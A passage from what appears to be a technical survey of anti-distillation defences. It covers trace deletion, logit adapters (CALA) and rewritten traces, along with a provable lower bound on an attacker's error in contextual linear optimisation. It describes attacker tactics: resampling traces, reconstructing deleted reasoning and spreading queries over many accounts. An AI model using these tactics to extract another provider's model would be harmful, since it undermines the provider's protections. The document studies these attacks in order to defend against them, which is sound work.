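The traces stay close to the originals with five deletions. On GSM8K, whose solutions are short, 15 deletions leave little of the reasoning, although the teacher's accuracy is still 88.9 per cent. TARS also does worse than ADS on perplexity, so its traces would be easier to detect using that measure. The GSM8K comparison is also unfavourable to ADS, since even the weakest setting shown leaves the teacher wrong on most problems, whereas Allouah and colleagues tested ADS with the teacher at 82 per cent.

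Hartman and colleagues prove that the detectability of random deletions grows at most linearly with their number, if the language model's next token depends only on a fixed number of earlier tokens. They also tested an attacker who requests each trace four times and picks one. This improved the student trained on ADS traces, but it did not improve the one trained on TARS traces and sometimes made it worse. An attacker might instead restore the missing text. Javaheri and colleagues argue that any defence is probably ineffective if its output contains enough information to reconstruct approximate traces, and TARS leaves many of the calculations in place. Honest users lose the sentences that express doubt or check the work, which they may need to judge an answer.

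Another recent method shows that the teacher's and student's accuracies can be misleading. Ma and colleagues rewrite traces after generation, and report that on GSM8K this raised the teacher's accuracy from 88.8 to 91.6 per cent and cut the student's from 57.7 to 8.6 per cent. Allouah and colleagues examined the published training traces and found that the median length had fallen from 240 words to 2. Such short traces give a student little reasoning to learn from, but they also prevent users from following the teacher's reasoning.

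*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* moves the defence's work from generation to training. The method, CALA, adds a small network that corrects the teacher's token scores without changing the teacher's parameters. A proxy student helps train this network but is not used when the teacher answers users, so the defence adds little computation at that stage. The provider can scale the correction from zero to full strength without retraining.

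CALA balances usefulness and protection at each training step. Let $u$ be the gradient of the objective that keeps the teacher's output natural and accurate, and $a$ the gradient of the protective one. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the combined gradient is

$$u+\lambda a,\qquad \lambda=\max\!\left(0,\ \kappa-\frac{\langle u,a\rangle}{\|a\|^2}\right).$$

Take $a=(1,0)$ and $\kappa=1$. If $u=(-0.5,1)$, the two objectives conflict, so $\lambda=1.5$ and the result is $(1,1)$. If $u=(2,1)$, it already points far enough in the protective direction, so $\lambda=0$. The rule guarantees a minimum of protective pressure at every step but sets no fixed limit on the loss of usefulness. BODAME instead sets a fixed limit on harm to honest users. CALA's threat model also includes only the passive attacker, who trains on the traces by ordinary next-token prediction.

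A defence can also act on many answers together. Hartman and colleagues cite a method by Diao and colleagues that uses shared randomness for similar prompts from different accounts. An individual user sees no disruption, but an attacker who combines answers from several accounts should get less variety. BODAME's fidelity constraint averages over separate answers, so it presumably would not limit such a change. Javaheri and colleagues also favour defences that consider related queries together, though related queries are hard to recognise when attackers spread them over many accounts.

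### A guarantee against attackers who match the answers

The evidence for these language-model defences is mainly experimental. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove a lower bound on the attacker's error for contextual linear optimisation, where a service predicts costs and returns the lowest-cost decision.

The service turns a context $x$, such as a user's history, into a vector of predicted costs $Px$. The attacker sees only the decision and fits its own matrix $P^a$. Multiplying every cost by the same positive number does not change the cheapest decision, so the attacker's error at $x$ is the angle between $P^ax$ and $Px$.

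The defence alters a decision only if a neighbouring one is nearly as good, meaning that rotating the predicted costs by an angle of at most $\varepsilon$ would make the neighbour optimal. The service picks at random from a list of the best decision and all such neighbours. It returns the same choice whenever the same list comes up, so repeating a query reveals nothing new.

Suppose the service decides whether to take or leave each of two items, with predicted costs of $-1$ and $-0.05$. The best decision is to take both. Rotating the cost vector by about 0.05 radians would bring the second item's cost to zero, so with $\varepsilon=0.1$ the candidates are "take both" and "take only the first". Half the time the service returns "take only the first", which costs 0.05 more. An attacker who treats this answer as optimal must predict a cost of zero or more for the second item, so the prediction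 is off by at least about 0.05 radians.

In general, let $\psi(x)$ be the smallest rotation of the true predicted costs that makes a neighbouring decision optimal, and let $\phi(x)$ be the same angle for the attacker's predicted costs. If the service has altered its answer at $x$ and the attacker's model makes that answer optimal, the error at $x$ is at least $\psi(x)+\phi(x)$. Averaging over contexts and random choices gives

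$$\mathbb E[\text{error}]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\left[\psi(x)\Big(1-\frac1{|\mathcal W(x)|}\Big)\right],$$

where $|\mathcal W(x)|$ is the number of candidates. In the example, this context contributes 0.025 to the bound, and the honest user's average extra cost is also 0.025. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the average extra cost is at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest distance between two decisions times the average length of the cost vector. For this context, that limit is about 0.14.

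The averaged bound covers only attackers whose fitted model makes the defended answer optimal for almost every context in $Q$ and almost every outcome of the players' random choices. Both players' predicted costs must also be nonzero. An attacker who matches only the answers to its own queries, or who treats some answers as noise, may fall outside the guarantee. Elmachtoub and colleagues leave attackers who explicitly model the defence to future work.

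For some services, no attacker meets this condition. In the two-item example, a linear predictor takes the second item on one side of a straight line through the origin of the cost plane and leaves it on the other. The service makes one random choice about the second item near the half of this line where it takes the first item, and another near the half where it leaves the first item. If it takes the second item both times, it takes that item in more than half the plane, which no straight line can reproduce. The same problem arises if it leaves the second item both times. Each item has a one-in-two chance of this problem, so both have it a quarter of the time. When both do and the contexts cover every direction, only a predictor that always outputs zero matches all the answers, and the theorem excludes that predictor. The bound for a single context still holds wherever an attacker matches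 an altered answer.

The experiments include attackers who fit the answers only approximately. With $\varepsilon=0.0015$ on synthetic problems, the errors of three attack strategies kept falling as the budget grew to 3,000 queries, but stayed above the near-zero errors they reached without the defence. In a video-recommendation task, an attacker who concentrated on contexts near the decision boundaries beat a simpler attacker when the defence was very weak. As the defence became stronger, its error grew more than the simpler attacker's, as expected when the service alters answers only near those boundaries.
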